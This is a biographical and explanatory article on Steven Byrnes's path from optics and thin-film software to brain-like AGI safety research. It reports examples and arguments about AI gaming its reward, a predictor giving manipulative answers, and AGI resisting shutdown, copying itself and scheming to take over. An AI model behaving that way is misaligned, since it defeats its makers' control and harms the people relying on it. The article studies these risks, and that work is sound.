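# Steven Byrnes's path from physics to brain-like AGI safety research at Astera

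## What did Byrnes do before he worked on AI safety?

Steven Byrnes is a physicist in the Boston area who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people do. He reserves the term for AI that could run the world by itself. He has worked on safety full-time since March 2021, first on a grant and now at the Astera Institute. He studies how to give good motivations to a future AI that learns the way the human brain does.

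Alignment means getting an AI to try to do what its makers intend. In *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, an episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, Byrnes distinguished it from safety, which for him concerns accidents, especially catastrophic ones, though he thinks alignment is by and large the way to get safety. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, and the reward function is the part of an RL system that scores what happens as good or bad. One of Byrnes's favourite examples of this going wrong is an RL algorithm that was supposed to teach a robot arm to grasp an object. The algorithm learned to put the arm between the object and the camera, so that it looked like a grasp. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots and agents, is first trained to predict text.

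Byrnes spent about fourteen years in physics before he turned to AI safety. He is the only source for much of this history, but anyone can inspect his papers and software.

### Harvard, Berkeley, Harvard

Byrnes reports on his website that in high school he was a winner of both the USA Math Olympiad and the USA Physics Olympiad, and that he took first place nationally in the Siemens Westinghouse Competition with a mathematics project. The project became his first publication, a 2003 paper on a class of combinatorial games, and he writes in *Formal physics publications* that it also won him a $100,000 scholarship. He studied physics and mathematics at Harvard from 2003 to 2007, then did a physics PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2007 to 2012.

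At Berkeley, Byrnes began in a group that studied ferroelectrics, crystals with a built-in electric polarisation, and contributed to work on the voltages they produce under light. He later worked with Feng Wang and Yuen-Ron Shen on a new solar cell design and on how dissolved ions gather at the surface of salt water. His dissertation, *Studies in Optics and Optoelectronics*, covered solar cells, laser physics and physical chemistry.

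From 2012 to 2015, Byrnes was a postdoc at Harvard with Federico Capasso, an applied physicist who co-invented the quantum-cascade laser, a source of infrared light.

One asks whether anybody could make electricity from the heat that Earth sheds into space. The planet emits about 10¹⁷ watts of infrared radiation, and the sky is colder than the ground, so in principle a heat engine could run between the two. Byrnes told Physics World's *Harvesting the Earth's infrared energy* that nobody had properly evaluated this flow as a source of energy. Byrnes, Blanchard and Capasso (2014), in *Harvesting renewable energy from Earth's mid-infrared emissions*, calculated the ceiling. Imagine a plate that faces the sky and radiates only at wavelengths of 8 to 13 micrometres, where the atmosphere is mostly transparent. An engine draws heat from its surroundings at temperature T_hot and dumps its waste heat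 into the plate at T_cold. Carnot's law, the general limit on heat engines, then gives

P ≤ P_dump × (T_hot / T_cold − 1),

where P_dump is the heat that the plate radiates to the sky minus the heat that it gets back. A colder plate makes the engine more efficient but sheds less heat. The most power therefore comes at some temperature in between, and the paper's limit is the power at that point.

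Using measurements of sky radiation from Lamont, Oklahoma, for 2011 and 2012, Byrnes and his colleagues calculated that the cold-plate design could produce at most 2.7 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and season, about as much as a solar panel of 1.5% efficiency. They preferred a second design, which replaces the cold plate with microscopic antennas. Sunlight could raise that design's limit perhaps fivefold, but it needs a diode that nobody had built. In an existing infrared device, the voltage would be about a thousandth of a volt, too low for the diode to favour one direction of current over the other. They also noted that earlier proposals for harvesting infrared had ignored the diode's own thermal noise, which led to the absurd result that a room-temperature device could draw useful power from room-temperature surroundings. In the Harvard engineering school's press release,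 *Infrared* (Harvard SEAS, 2014), Byrnes said nobody can tell whether the idea is worth pursuing "until you sit down and do the calculation".

The other paper concerns meta-lenses, which bend light with tiny pillars on a flat surface instead of with curved glass. A useful lens has a billion or more adjustable parameters and no regular pattern to simplify the problem. Simulating even a millimetre-wide lens directly takes a powerful supercomputer. In *Designing large, high-efficiency, high-numerical-aperture, transmissive meta-lenses for visible light*, Byrnes, Lenef and colleagues (2015) presented a design method that avoids this problem. Away from the centre of a lens, the delay that the surface must impose on the light wave rises and resets in a sawtooth pattern, and neighbouring teeth are almost the same width. Designers had been placing pillars on a fixed grid, regardless of where the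 teeth fell. Byrnes and colleagues instead repeated one pattern of pillars per tooth, which made the lens a patchwork of nearly identical gratings that were each easy to simulate.

The approximation improves as the lens grows. In one example, neighbouring patches two millimetres from the centre differ by less than 0.04% in each dimension. The method fails at the very centre, so the team kept the old method there, for about 1% of the area. A desktop computer can then handle the whole design. The paper's best-known figure, 79% efficiency for yellow light, is a prediction from these simulations.

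### The tmm software

Byrnes's most widely used work in physics may be tmm (for "transfer matrix method"), a free program that calculates how much light a stack of thin layers, such as coated glass or a solar cell, reflects and transmits. Some light reflects at every boundary in the stack, and these reflections interfere with one another. The program also calculates the absorption at any depth, which Byrnes describes in *tmm* as very important for modelling solar cells. The release list on piwheels' *tmm* page runs from October 2012, the year he finished his PhD, to November 2024, more than three years after he left physics.

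Byrnes (2016), in *Multilayer optical calculations*, derives the formulas behind the program, beginning with a single surface. Each material has a refractive index n, which measures how much it slows light. For light that arrives head-on, passing from index n₁ to index n₂, the reflected wave has the amplitude

r = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂),

as a fraction of the incoming wave, and the reflected share of the power is R = r². Air has an index of about 1 and ordinary glass about 1.5. That makes r = −0.5/2.5 = −0.2 and R = 0.04, so a glass surface throws back about 4% of the light. A window pane has two surfaces and is far thicker than a wavelength of light, which lets the program discard the wave's phase and simply add up power. With the echoes between the two faces included, the pane reflects about 7.7%.

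In a thin coating the phase matters. Byrnes gives each layer a two-by-two matrix, which relates the forward and backward waves at one boundary to those at the next. Multiplying the matrices in order gives a single matrix for the whole stack, and r is the ratio of two of its entries. For one coating on glass the result is short enough to write down:

r = (r₁ + r₂e^(2iδ)) / (1 + r₁r₂e^(2iδ)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reflection amplitudes for the coating's upper and lower surfaces, and δ is the phase that light gains in one crossing. An antireflective coating works by making the two reflections partly cancel. If the coating has an index of 1.38 and is a quarter of a wavelength thick, light that goes down and back up returns half a cycle late, so e^(2iδ) = −1. With r₁ ≈ −0.160 and r₂ ≈ −0.042, R drops from 4% to about 1.4%.

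Byrnes acknowledges that nearly all of this is textbook material. He wrote the notes because certain parts were hard to find worked out explicitly and consistently. He had trouble finding the equations for power flow and absorption without typos, so he tested whether their results were continuous from one layer to the next and agreed with simple cases. He also compared his program with other people's, and the results agreed perfectly except where the light starts or ends in an absorbing material. There the standard formulas can give a transmitted share above 100%, even though nothing in the stack amplifies the light. Byrnes admits that this "had me confused at first", and in an appendix he traces it to interference between the incoming and reflected waves just in front of the surface. Elsewhere he sorts six textbooks by the sign convention each uses for reflection, and warns that researchers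 have studied physically impossible solutions in various papers on light-amplifying materials.

Other people have used or built on the program. *TMM-Fast* (2021) is a parallelised rewrite of it, meant for designing coatings automatically. Another solver, *DiffTMM*, ran about 190 times faster than Byrnes's code on a batch of sixteen calculations, according to its developers' PyPI page. Fressengeas uses Byrnes's notes and software to teach a class at the University of Lorraine (*Transfer Matrix Method*).

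### Wikipedia and cold fusion

The notes resemble the Wikipedia articles Byrnes worked on in his spare time. On his user page, he describes himself as a prolific writer and editor of articles between 2005 and 2018, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. He also drew diagrams and animations for them, which he released into the public domain. One compares electrical resistance to a water pipe full of hair. Another shows four radioactive atoms beside four hundred, to illustrate how the randomness of decay evens out as the number of atoms grows. Several relate closely to his paid work, including ones on the maximum efficiency of a solar cell and the statistic engineers use to judge a clock's stability.

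Byrnes told Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he likes "patiently arguing on technical points online for extended periods of time" and had been doing it since his early days on Wikipedia. He also said that he hates hands-on work and management and is bad at both.

Byrnes spent four years on cold fusion. Nuclear fusion normally requires enormous temperatures, but in 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a news conference that they had found evidence of it in palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), many groups tried to reproduce the result, most of them failed, and within months the prevailing view was that the claims were disreputable as well as false. *Gatekeeping* describes this as one of the most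 public episodes of gatekeeping in modern science.

Byrnes wanted to judge cold fusion for himself. According to the passage from his website that Shapira read out, he made a hobby of going through its proponents' papers and arguments, and after 29 blog posts he concluded that the mainstream was right and that cold fusion does not exist. The blog also gave him an excuse to write tutorials on quantum optics, nuclear physics and statistical mechanics. His conclusion is weak evidence about cold fusion because he ran no experiments, but the project shows that he was willing to examine a discredited claim at length and in public, and to report an unexciting answer.

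### Draper

From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes's day job was as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Draper had belonged to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until, according to its souvenir history (Draper, 2019), it became independent on 1 July 1973, after conflicts in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The history counts the Apollo and Fleet Ballistic Missile programmes among the laboratory's successes. Olin College describes Draper's field as technology for national security, space exploration, health care and energy, with particular expertise in guidance and navigation. Draper's engineers work on problems for customers, and a physicist there can expect to change subject often.

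Byrnes summarizes his own part as "algorithms, system design, simulations, and trade studies". An algorithm here might turn raw sensor readings into a position. System design settles which components a device needs and how they fit together, and a simulation predicts how the device will behave before it is built. *System engineering trade studies*, a work from Virginia Tech, defines a trade study as a process for finding the best of several viable alternatives when none clearly stands out. According to guidance from FHWA, the US highway agency, the team agrees on criteria, compares the alternatives against them, using a model or simulation if needed, and records the decision. A 2019 paper that Byrnes wrote with D. K. Freeman somewhat resembles a trade study, since it looks for the best frequency for sending power wirelessly into the body and weighs efficiency against the power received.

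Byrnes's work at Draper covered atomic clocks, telescopes, satellites, transistors and lidar on a chip (lidar measures distance with laser light). He told Brain Inspired that he was also picking up machine learning on the job and getting involved in projects on brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a machine. He was more modest with Shapira, saying he did "a little bit" of each. The modest version fits his publication list better, since none of the five Draper papers on it is about machine learning.

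Byrnes already knew the argument that AGI might be dangerous. He had heard about AGI now and then during the 2010s and had read (in 2016, he thinks) *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on what could happen if machines came to outthink people. He did not act on it. He told Shapira he remembered thinking, "This is an AI problem and I'm a physicist", and hoping that other people would deal with it. He changed his mind only in 2018 or 2019, when he had finished the cold fusion blog and wanted a new hobby.

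## How did a spare-time hobby become a full-time job?

Byrnes told Brain Inspired in 2022 that he had at first hoped only to learn enough in his free time to leave intelligent comments on other people's blog posts. In that interview he said he had started "maybe four years ago", which would be 2018, but in a review of his own work at the end of 2022 he wrote that he had started around 2019. He posted an hour-long introductory talk on the subject in June 2019, so he had probably been reading for some months by then.

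Most of the activity took place on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a topic, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for alignment research. In one early thread, Byrnes proposed that nothing systematically pushes an AI's top-level goals in any direction, apart from randomness and programmers who shut the system down and edit it. After another commenter gave counterexamples, Byrnes listed six exceptions to his claim and asked whether he had missed any. One was that an AI would erase a self-defeating preference, and another was that evolution among self-copying AIs would favour goals that help them spread.

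### Jeff Hawkins and the uniform cortex

Byrnes's hobby took its direction from a podcast he heard in 2019, in which Lex Fridman interviewed Jeff Hawkins. Hawkins had invented the Palm Pilot handheld computer and now ran Numenta, a company that tries to work out how the brain computes and to build AI on the same principles. He thought the hard part was done and that, if AI researchers took up his ideas, machines with human-like intelligence were less than 20 years away. Byrnes wrote up the interview on LessWrong.

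He became interested in cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that the whole cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm. The human cortex is a folded sheet about 3 millimetres thick and, when flattened, the size of a large dinner napkin. It makes up around three-quarters of the brain, and its different areas handle vision, movement, language and planning. Hawkins described it as some 150,000 columns, each covering about one square millimetre, with nearly the same cells and wiring throughout. On this view, a patch of cortex processes vision because it receives visual signals, and it would have learned to do something else if it had received different ones. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle in the 1970s.

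As evidence, Hawkins said in the interview that different areas of the cortex look much alike under a microscope. He also argued that what an area does depends on the input it receives. People who are born blind use their visual cortex for other purposes, and he recalled an experiment in which an animal could see after a scientist had connected its optic nerve to a different part of the cortex. In his 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, he added an argument from evolution. The human cortex expanded within a few million years, which is probably too short a time to evolve many complex new abilities one by one, but long enough to make more copies of a circuit that already worked. People can also program computers, a skill that natural selection cannot have prepared them for.

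Tissue that looks the same may not compute the same thing, so none of this settles the matter. A LessWrong reader raised this objection with Byrnes, citing a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm had designed on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the chip that its wiring diagram did not show, and patches of cortex might also differ in ways we can't see. Byrnes replied that he still thought the hypothesis broadly right. The evidence from blindness and rewiring partly answers the objection, since a patch that can take over another's job cannot be very specialised for its own, but it doesn't show how well the patch does the new job.

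In 2019 Byrnes was impressed but cautious. He wrote that too many people claim to understand the secrets of the brain for him to give much weight to any one of them. He became only slightly more inclined to expect brain-like AGI soon, mainly because of the uniformity claim. Even that claim seemed hard to reconcile with the range of human instincts, such as an intuitive feel for physics or for living things, and the interview did not discuss these.

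He was less enthusiastic about Hawkins's account of what the columns do. Grid cells are neurons that help an animal track its location, and Hawkins proposed that the cortex uses the same machinery to navigate objects and even ideas, such as logarithms. Byrnes worked through a toy version with three rings of 9, 10 and 11 neurons, with one neuron active in each. A step to the right moves the activity one place along every ring, and a step to the left moves it back. Because no two of the numbers share a factor, the combination of active neurons repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 neurons can label 990 positions. Byrnes thought this was an ingenious way around the limitations of biology, but probably not something AI should copy. He found the part about abstract thought sketchy.

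If Hawkins was right, though, a brain-like AI would be very hard to interpret. Its model of the world would have trillions of entries, with separate ones for a wet shirt, a folded shirt and a shirt on the floor, and for how each one looks and how it feels. Byrnes guessed that it might take 1,000 person-years to interpret one second of such a machine's thought.

Hawkins dismissed the idea that any of this could be dangerous, and Byrnes concluded that Hawkins had never heard the arguments from anyone able to explain them. People who worried about AGI seemed to be ignoring Hawkins. Byrnes told Shapira that nobody in AGI safety at the time appeared to be asking whether Hawkins was right and, if so, what would follow for making AGI safe. That is a little too strong, at least about whether Hawkins was right. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, pointed to LessWrong discussions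 of the hypothesis by two other people, one of them from 2015. He has since added a warning to that post that he wrote it early in his self-education in neuroscience and that it has a number of mistakes.

When he reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in early 2021, Byrnes still more or less accepted cortical uniformity but divided the brain differently from Hawkins. Hawkins separated a "new" cortex, which he considered the seat of intelligence, from the "old" rest of the brain. Byrnes knew that this would annoy neuroscientists, because birds and reptiles have a close relative of the cortex and supposedly old parts such as the cerebellum also expanded in humans. He divided the brain into a Learning Subsystem, whose parts initially contain no useful knowledge, however old they are, and genetically specified circuits, which he later called the Steering Subsystem.

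Byrnes also responded to Hawkins's argument about safety, which compared the cortex to a map that has no desires of its own. He agreed that goals come from elsewhere in the brain. But he argued that somebody would still have to write the part of the machine that judges its ideas good or bad, because Hawkins wanted robots sent to Mars to build things rather than lie in the sun all day. Byrnes did not know what to put in that part, and he did not think Hawkins knew either.

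### Tool AI, and why he gave it up

Byrnes at first hoped an AGI could do without such goals. His early posts drew on GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, and overlap with his interest in Hawkins. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, from August 2019, already borrows from Hawkins to describe how the brain learns.

Self-supervised learning means hiding part of some data and training a system to predict the hidden part from the rest. To predict the next frames of a film in which a rock is falling, the system has to learn that rocks stop at the ground. Byrnes thought that enough of this training might produce an AGI that understood the world without wanting to change it. He reasoned that after a bad prediction, the training procedure adjusts the system so that it would have done better on that item. The procedure does not reward the system for making later items easier to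 predict, for instance by threatening people until they feed it files full of zeros.

Under his conditions, the system would only answer questions. Its makers would fix the training data in advance, freeze the system after training, and get answers by adapting its ordinary predictions instead of building a new output. People would ask it only about worlds without AGI, for example how someone in such a world might design a better solar cell, because otherwise a prediction might make itself true.

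On the same day Byrnes posted *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, which he marked "low confidence". It addressed a different objection, that even if somebody built a safe question-answerer, companies would make more money from an AI that acts, so the world would have to agree never to build that kind. Byrnes replied that people will always be tempted by something more powerful and less safe, so the world has to stop somewhere. He argued that question-answerers were a good place to stop, because a rule that AGIs may only put pixels on a screen is clear and outside auditors could perhaps check it.

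He began to have doubts within two weeks. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he described how a predictor could go wrong if it ended up, by accident or on purpose, in an interactive setting. Once its model of the world included the effects of its own answers, it could start to give manipulative answers instead of honest predictions. He added a note to the first post saying he was now less sure of its safety argument.

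When a reader of his 2021 review asked whether a cortex without a judge would make the perfect tool AI, Byrnes said that he had been very taken with the idea for a month or two but had since cooled on it. He said it did not offer the safety guarantees he had expected. He had also come to think that people would not settle for it, because they want robots and a life without work, and that they would agree to stop only if they had rock-solid proof that AI agents lead to catastrophe. This was a reversal of his 2019 position.

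His most important reason was that a pure predictor would not be competent enough. Byrnes pictures the cortex as many small models, each making predictions. A model gains influence when its predictions come true, and separately when it leads to reward. Without reward, a brain connected to an arm would have no basis for choosing between "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still", because whichever prediction it adopted would come true.

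Byrnes argued that the same holds for thinking, so it applies even to a question-answering system with no arm to move. "When I meet this kind of problem, I will break it into parts" is also a prediction that comes true whenever the system acts on it, and so is "I will keep going down this dead end". Without reward, the system has no way to learn which habits of thought work. It could still answer questions that can be answered immediately, as Byrnes thought GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, did, but harder questions need strategy. He was sceptical but not certain, and said he would not want to strongly discourage others from pursuing the idea.

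Byrnes's argument has a gap, because people write down their reasoning, so a system that predicts text can learn some strategies by imitation. But developers have since used reinforcement learning to make LLMs better at working through hard problems, as one would roughly expect from his argument.

### The 2021 grant

Byrnes did all this in his spare time. He ended the August 2019 post on self-supervised learning with a list of open questions and said he could not tackle them all himself because he had a full-time job. He left that job in March 2021, announcing that, "out of the blue", he had received a grant to work on AGI safety for a year. He thanked Beth Barnes, a safety researcher who later founded the AI-testing organisation METR, and the donor lottery of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to give where it does the most good.

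In a donor lottery, people pool money they plan to donate, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of directing the whole pot and on average still directs $5,000. The lottery saves effort because only the winner has to search for a good recipient, and the sum is large enough to justify a careful search. The winner can also choose someone who has not applied for funding, although the Centre requires individual recipients to submit documents for its checks.

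That suited a physicist who had no job in the field and whose main credential was a couple of years of blog posts. Barnes was backing several people at the time, and one of them welcomed Byrnes to the group in the comments and remarked on how different their research was.

Byrnes planned to study the latest thinking about what algorithm the brain runs and apply it to AGI safety. He also wanted neuroscientists to discuss what would happen if they succeeded. The money seems to have lasted longer than the year, since he credits the same source with supporting the series of posts he finished in May 2022.

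### Why he publishes on forums

Byrnes says he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He wrote this in a 2024 comment on Manifund, a website for funding projects, urging people to donate to Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong. Although a fundraising appeal may encourage generous praise, he had given the team $3,250 himself the year before, and the early forum threads support his account. He had no colleagues in the field, and strangers on the forum answered his arguments.

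Byrnes wrote that he sometimes considers sending his safety ideas to peer-reviewed journals but decides against it every time he thinks it through. He prefers online forums because he finds their comment threads far more productive than those elsewhere on the internet, which is also why he has not moved to a newsletter platform such as Substack. The forums' readers share background knowledge and habits of argument, and he has come to know many of them over the years. He compares the threads to the letters of earlier scientists, citing 7,500 by Darwin and 14,000 by Einstein.

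Readers can catch errors in research posted online. In the opening post of his 2022 series, Byrnes claimed that an AI as capable as a person could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less per hour in electricity than the Massachusetts minimum wage, then $14.25. A reader pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, so the machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes had remembered a figure of 12 watts and never checked it. He changed 10,000 to 1,000, which lowered the cost to about $2 an hour at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour he had assumed.

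Any careful reader could have caught that mistake, but much of Byrnes's work is harder to check. At the end of 2022 he wrote that he was quite sure nobody else in AI safety cared about the role of certain receptors in the lateral septum, a small region deep in the brain. A forum of AI researchers is a poor substitute for review by neuroscientists on such questions, and its comments can improve his reasoning about AI more than his understanding of the brain.

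### The Intro series

The main product of the grant, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), was unplanned. In late 2021 Byrnes was writing a technical post when he realised that it concerned a detail that rested on many beliefs and terms nobody else would understand. He started a background section, which grew into a series of 15 posts that reorganised almost everything he had written and thought about since he entered the field. Writing the series took up nearly all his working time until May 2022.

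The first post in Byrnes's series explains the problem, the next six describe how he thinks the brain works, and the remaining eight apply that to AGI safety. When the last part was out, he posted a notice titled *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, in which he compared the series' length to that of a 300-page book and said he had tried to make it easy to skim. The series ends with seven open problems for other people to work on.

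He has kept rewriting it. By the end of 2022 he knew that parts of the neuroscience would have to change, though he said the mistakes were almost all in passages he had flagged as speculative and did not affect his conclusions about safety. He made a large round of edits in 2024. In 2025 Ash Dorsey turned the posts into a PDF, now 225 pages long, which Byrnes put on a preprint server for people who wanted to print or cite it.

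Byrnes revised the series again in January 2026, adding an eighth research problem, the design of reward functions. The series is not about LLMs, but he wrote in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that he had to mention them in more and more places. In early 2022 he had hardly needed to defend the idea that an AI will exploit loopholes in its instructions, because everyone in the field had seen it happen. After chatbots arrived, many people came to think this problem was solved, and he added a section on why he does not expect the solution to carry over to brain-like AGI. He revised the opening post again in June 2026.

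## What problem did he choose, and do his reasons hold up?

Byrnes is still preparing for the danger that worried him as a hobbyist in 2019. At the end of 2025 he laid out his reasoning, which comes down to five premises:

1. Human intelligence comes mostly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex.
2. This algorithm differs from LLMs and is more powerful.
3. Nobody knows today how it works.
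4. Someday somebody will reverse-engineer it or reinvent something like it, and the result will be AGI, followed by superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.
5. Unless somebody invents new techniques first, that AI will have dangerous motives and will scheme to take over the world.

He expects such an AI to be useful and profitable as long as its makers can control it. After that, they will depend on it having good motives, and he thinks nobody knows how to give it those.

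Byrnes told Shapira in August 2025 that he considers the brain-like approach the most likely route to AGI and perhaps the only practical one. He usually presents it as a possibility to plan for, because the stronger claim is hard to argue for. He draws an analogy to the fast Fourier transform, a method of splitting a signal into its frequencies, which people kept reinventing because it is the best way to do the job. He suggests there may likewise be one natural algorithm for getting ambitious projects done.

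### Two subsystems and an empty slot

Byrnes's account rests on the division of the brain that he drew when he reviewed Hawkins's book. In *My AGI safety research*, his 2024 review, he assigns the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few smaller areas to the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of human brain volume. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds the brain's version of what programmers call business logic, which in tax software includes rules such as attaching an extra form for a company in Texas. Byrnes thinks a brain needs hundreds or thousands of such rules. One makes a starving person tolerate more pain, and another makes people flinch from a fast-growing dark shape.

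An itch involves both subsystems. As Byrnes explained it to Shapira, a small group of cells in the brainstem receives a signal from the skin and sends out three others. One produces the feeling of an itch, another forces attention onto it, and the third acts as a reward signal that marks the itch as bad and relief as good. A baby soon learns to scratch, although nothing in its genome specifies the arm movement.

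Byrnes regards the arrangement as a form of model-based RL, in which a system learns a model of the world and plans with it. The innate drives serve as the reward function, the part he had found missing from Hawkins's plans. He imagines future AI researchers with a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and no idea what to put in it. At first they will try something obvious, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and patch it. This stops working once the system can predict that it will be switched off and plan to avoid it. If the researchers notice in time, they may search the literature for a reward function that still works, and Byrnes wants them to find one.

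He describes his account of the two subsystems as a synthesis of other people's findings. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the synthesis remarkable and agrees that alignment researchers can learn from how the steering part teaches the learning part. Some of the details are guesswork. For example, Byrnes has proposed that a particular group of cells in the hypothalamus triggers laughter, but as far as he knows, nobody has measured this.

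### Why would the AI be ruthless?

Byrnes (2026), in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, argues that an AI which chooses its actions by RL, or by searching through plans, will tend to be callous unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Its makers have to write the reward function as computer code, and the algorithm pursues a high score on that code, whether or not the code captures what they intended. He recalls a program, evolved by a graduate student to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board, that learned to move so far from the other pieces that the opposing program crashed and lost. An AI that could carry out equally inventive plans in the real world would have reason to stop people from switching it off, to copy itself and to gather resources, because these things help with almost any goal.

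Better code might not be enough, because an agent forms its goals from the rewards it has received so far. It has no attachment to any part of the reward function that has never come into play, and an agent that understood its own workings might delete that part before it ever took effect.

Byrnes argues that understanding what its makers meant, as a clever AI presumably would, does not change what the AI's code rewards. If aliens announced that they had created us and had intended us to eat our children, we would understand them and still resist. He also objects to simple rewards, such as a supervisor pressing an "approve" button. He suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any such proposal, which makes it easier to see that an AI could also get its reward by kidnapping the supervisor's children. Laws and markets might keep AGIs well-behaved while they benefited from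 cooperating with us, but that benefit would end once they could run the world without us.

Critics also point out that RL does not produce perfect maximisers. Byrnes agrees, but says that muddled goals do not make an agent kind. One that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

These are good replies to anyone who expects AI to be kind by default. They are less convincing as a forecast, because most of the known cases come from systems that had learned only a game or a simulation. Byrnes himself says that the human brain is the most capable RL system in existence and that most people are not ruthless. He infers that our innate drives include an unusual kind of reward function. If kindness came mainly from upbringing, or from living among equals, copying those drives would achieve much less.

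### Human social instincts

Byrnes thinks that innate drives and life experience together produce adult goals, and that the drives are critical. In a comment under *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), he notes that plenty of sociopaths grow up in loving families.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) gives the example of someone who is proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses. Her genes don't encode anything about Disney princesses, but she may have an innate drive to win the approval of people she admires, and the older children she admired at school may have been princess experts. She would have learned the names and plots to impress them, and the knowledge would have become part of how she saw herself. Alternatively, she may have loved the films so much that this love gradually became part of her self-image. At another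 school, the same drives might have led her to memorise baseball scores. The makers of an AGI would choose its drives and some of its experience, and would need to predict what goals would result.

This gives Byrnes a modest reason to study people. Nobody has a brain-like AGI to experiment on, but humans, including psychopaths, provide real data about which drives and life experiences lead to which goals. His bolder idea is to adapt some human instincts for AGI, since at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we do. The difficulty is determining what counts as sufficiently human-like.

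Finding the instincts is hard because the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, you feel something different than if the admirer were Fang. *My AGI safety research* describes such facts as patterns among a huge number of unlabelled ones in the cortex, yet the right pattern somehow triggers the right reaction in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes told Shapira about a study in mice that found cells in the hypothalamus whose activity rises over days of isolation, and other cells that reduce that activity when another mouse touches the isolated one. This is good evidence that a social drive can reside in the hypothalamus, though loneliness in mice is very different from a human sense of justice.

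### Two plans, and what worries him about each

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two kinds of alignment plan in mind. One is to directly plant desires that people approve of in the AI at some point in its training, and the other is to give it a reward function inspired by human social instincts. His main worry about the first is that the AI keeps learning afterwards. As it forms new concepts and discovers options that nobody considered when they planted the desire, the desire may not survive or may come to mean something else. By July 2026, he was much more pessimistic about this approach than about the reward function.

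Byrnes singles out two drives for that alternative. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. He says that this drive by itself might produce an AI that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward depends on what others think of oneself, and in people it leads to pride and to respect for norms and other people's wishes. The two drives would have to work together. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

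His biggest worry about this plan is that human instincts may have good effects only in someone who lives at human speed, among people of similar power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines the shame of being caught, but a superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover. Byrnes presents the question as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and that Lee Kuan Yew held great power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power or no social contact tend to start behaving badly or irrationally. Lee's example is weak evidence about how a machine that could outwit everybody would behave, and Byrnes does not claim to have a workable plan of either kind.

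### Why this niche?

Byrnes has therefore chosen a problem that may have no solution and concerns a machine that does not yet exist. He argues that the problem is important, tractable and neglected. If brain-like AGI arrives, he thinks the choice of reward function will be by far the most important chance to influence its motives. He sees humans as evidence that a solution exists. Researchers can look for it before anyone builds the machine, but very few people are doing so.

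He gives two answers when people ask why he does not work on LLMs instead. The answer he calls diplomatic is that nobody knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so safety researchers should prepare for more than one kind, and even fewer of them are preparing for brain-like AGI than for LLMs. His undiplomatic answer is that LLMs will probably plateau before they reach AGI, and that the people who succeed will be building something more like a brain. In *My AGI safety research*, he joked that the plateau would come "any day now" while admitting that none had appeared so far.

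Byrnes puts the risk of doom at about 90%. When he gave Shapira that figure in August 2025, he said he had more or less made it up, and that it referred to AI in his lifetime, not next year's LLMs. He reluctantly gave the same number when Shapira asked again in early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. He compares the situation to the point in a film where the hero has no way home and the villain's scheme is about to succeed, but with no scriptwriters to count on for a rescue. He said he has a hard time imagining things going well, but that this is partly a fact about him. The figure covers more than his own research problem, because he also thinks people could ignore or botch a good technical plan.

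### Has his forecast about LLMs held up?

In August 2025 Byrnes told Shapira that LLMs would not take over the world and wipe out humanity, "Not now, not ever." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would do Nobel-level research in 2027. Byrnes considered this too unlikely to affect his plans, though he would not give a probability.

His reason concerned how LLMs learn. An LLM keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. While it works on a task, it can add new ideas only to its context window, the text in front of it, and Byrnes thinks it copes worse as those ideas pile up and depend on one another. He predicted that if an LLM were trained without any mention of linear algebra and then given a textbook on the subject, it would do terribly on the exercises. But a person who runs a factory for months learns the quirks of each machine,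 supplier and employee, and keeps that knowledge. In early 2026 he gave Shapira a more extreme example. Humans invented science, technology and a global economy without outside help, and he doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed box could do anything similar in thousands of years.

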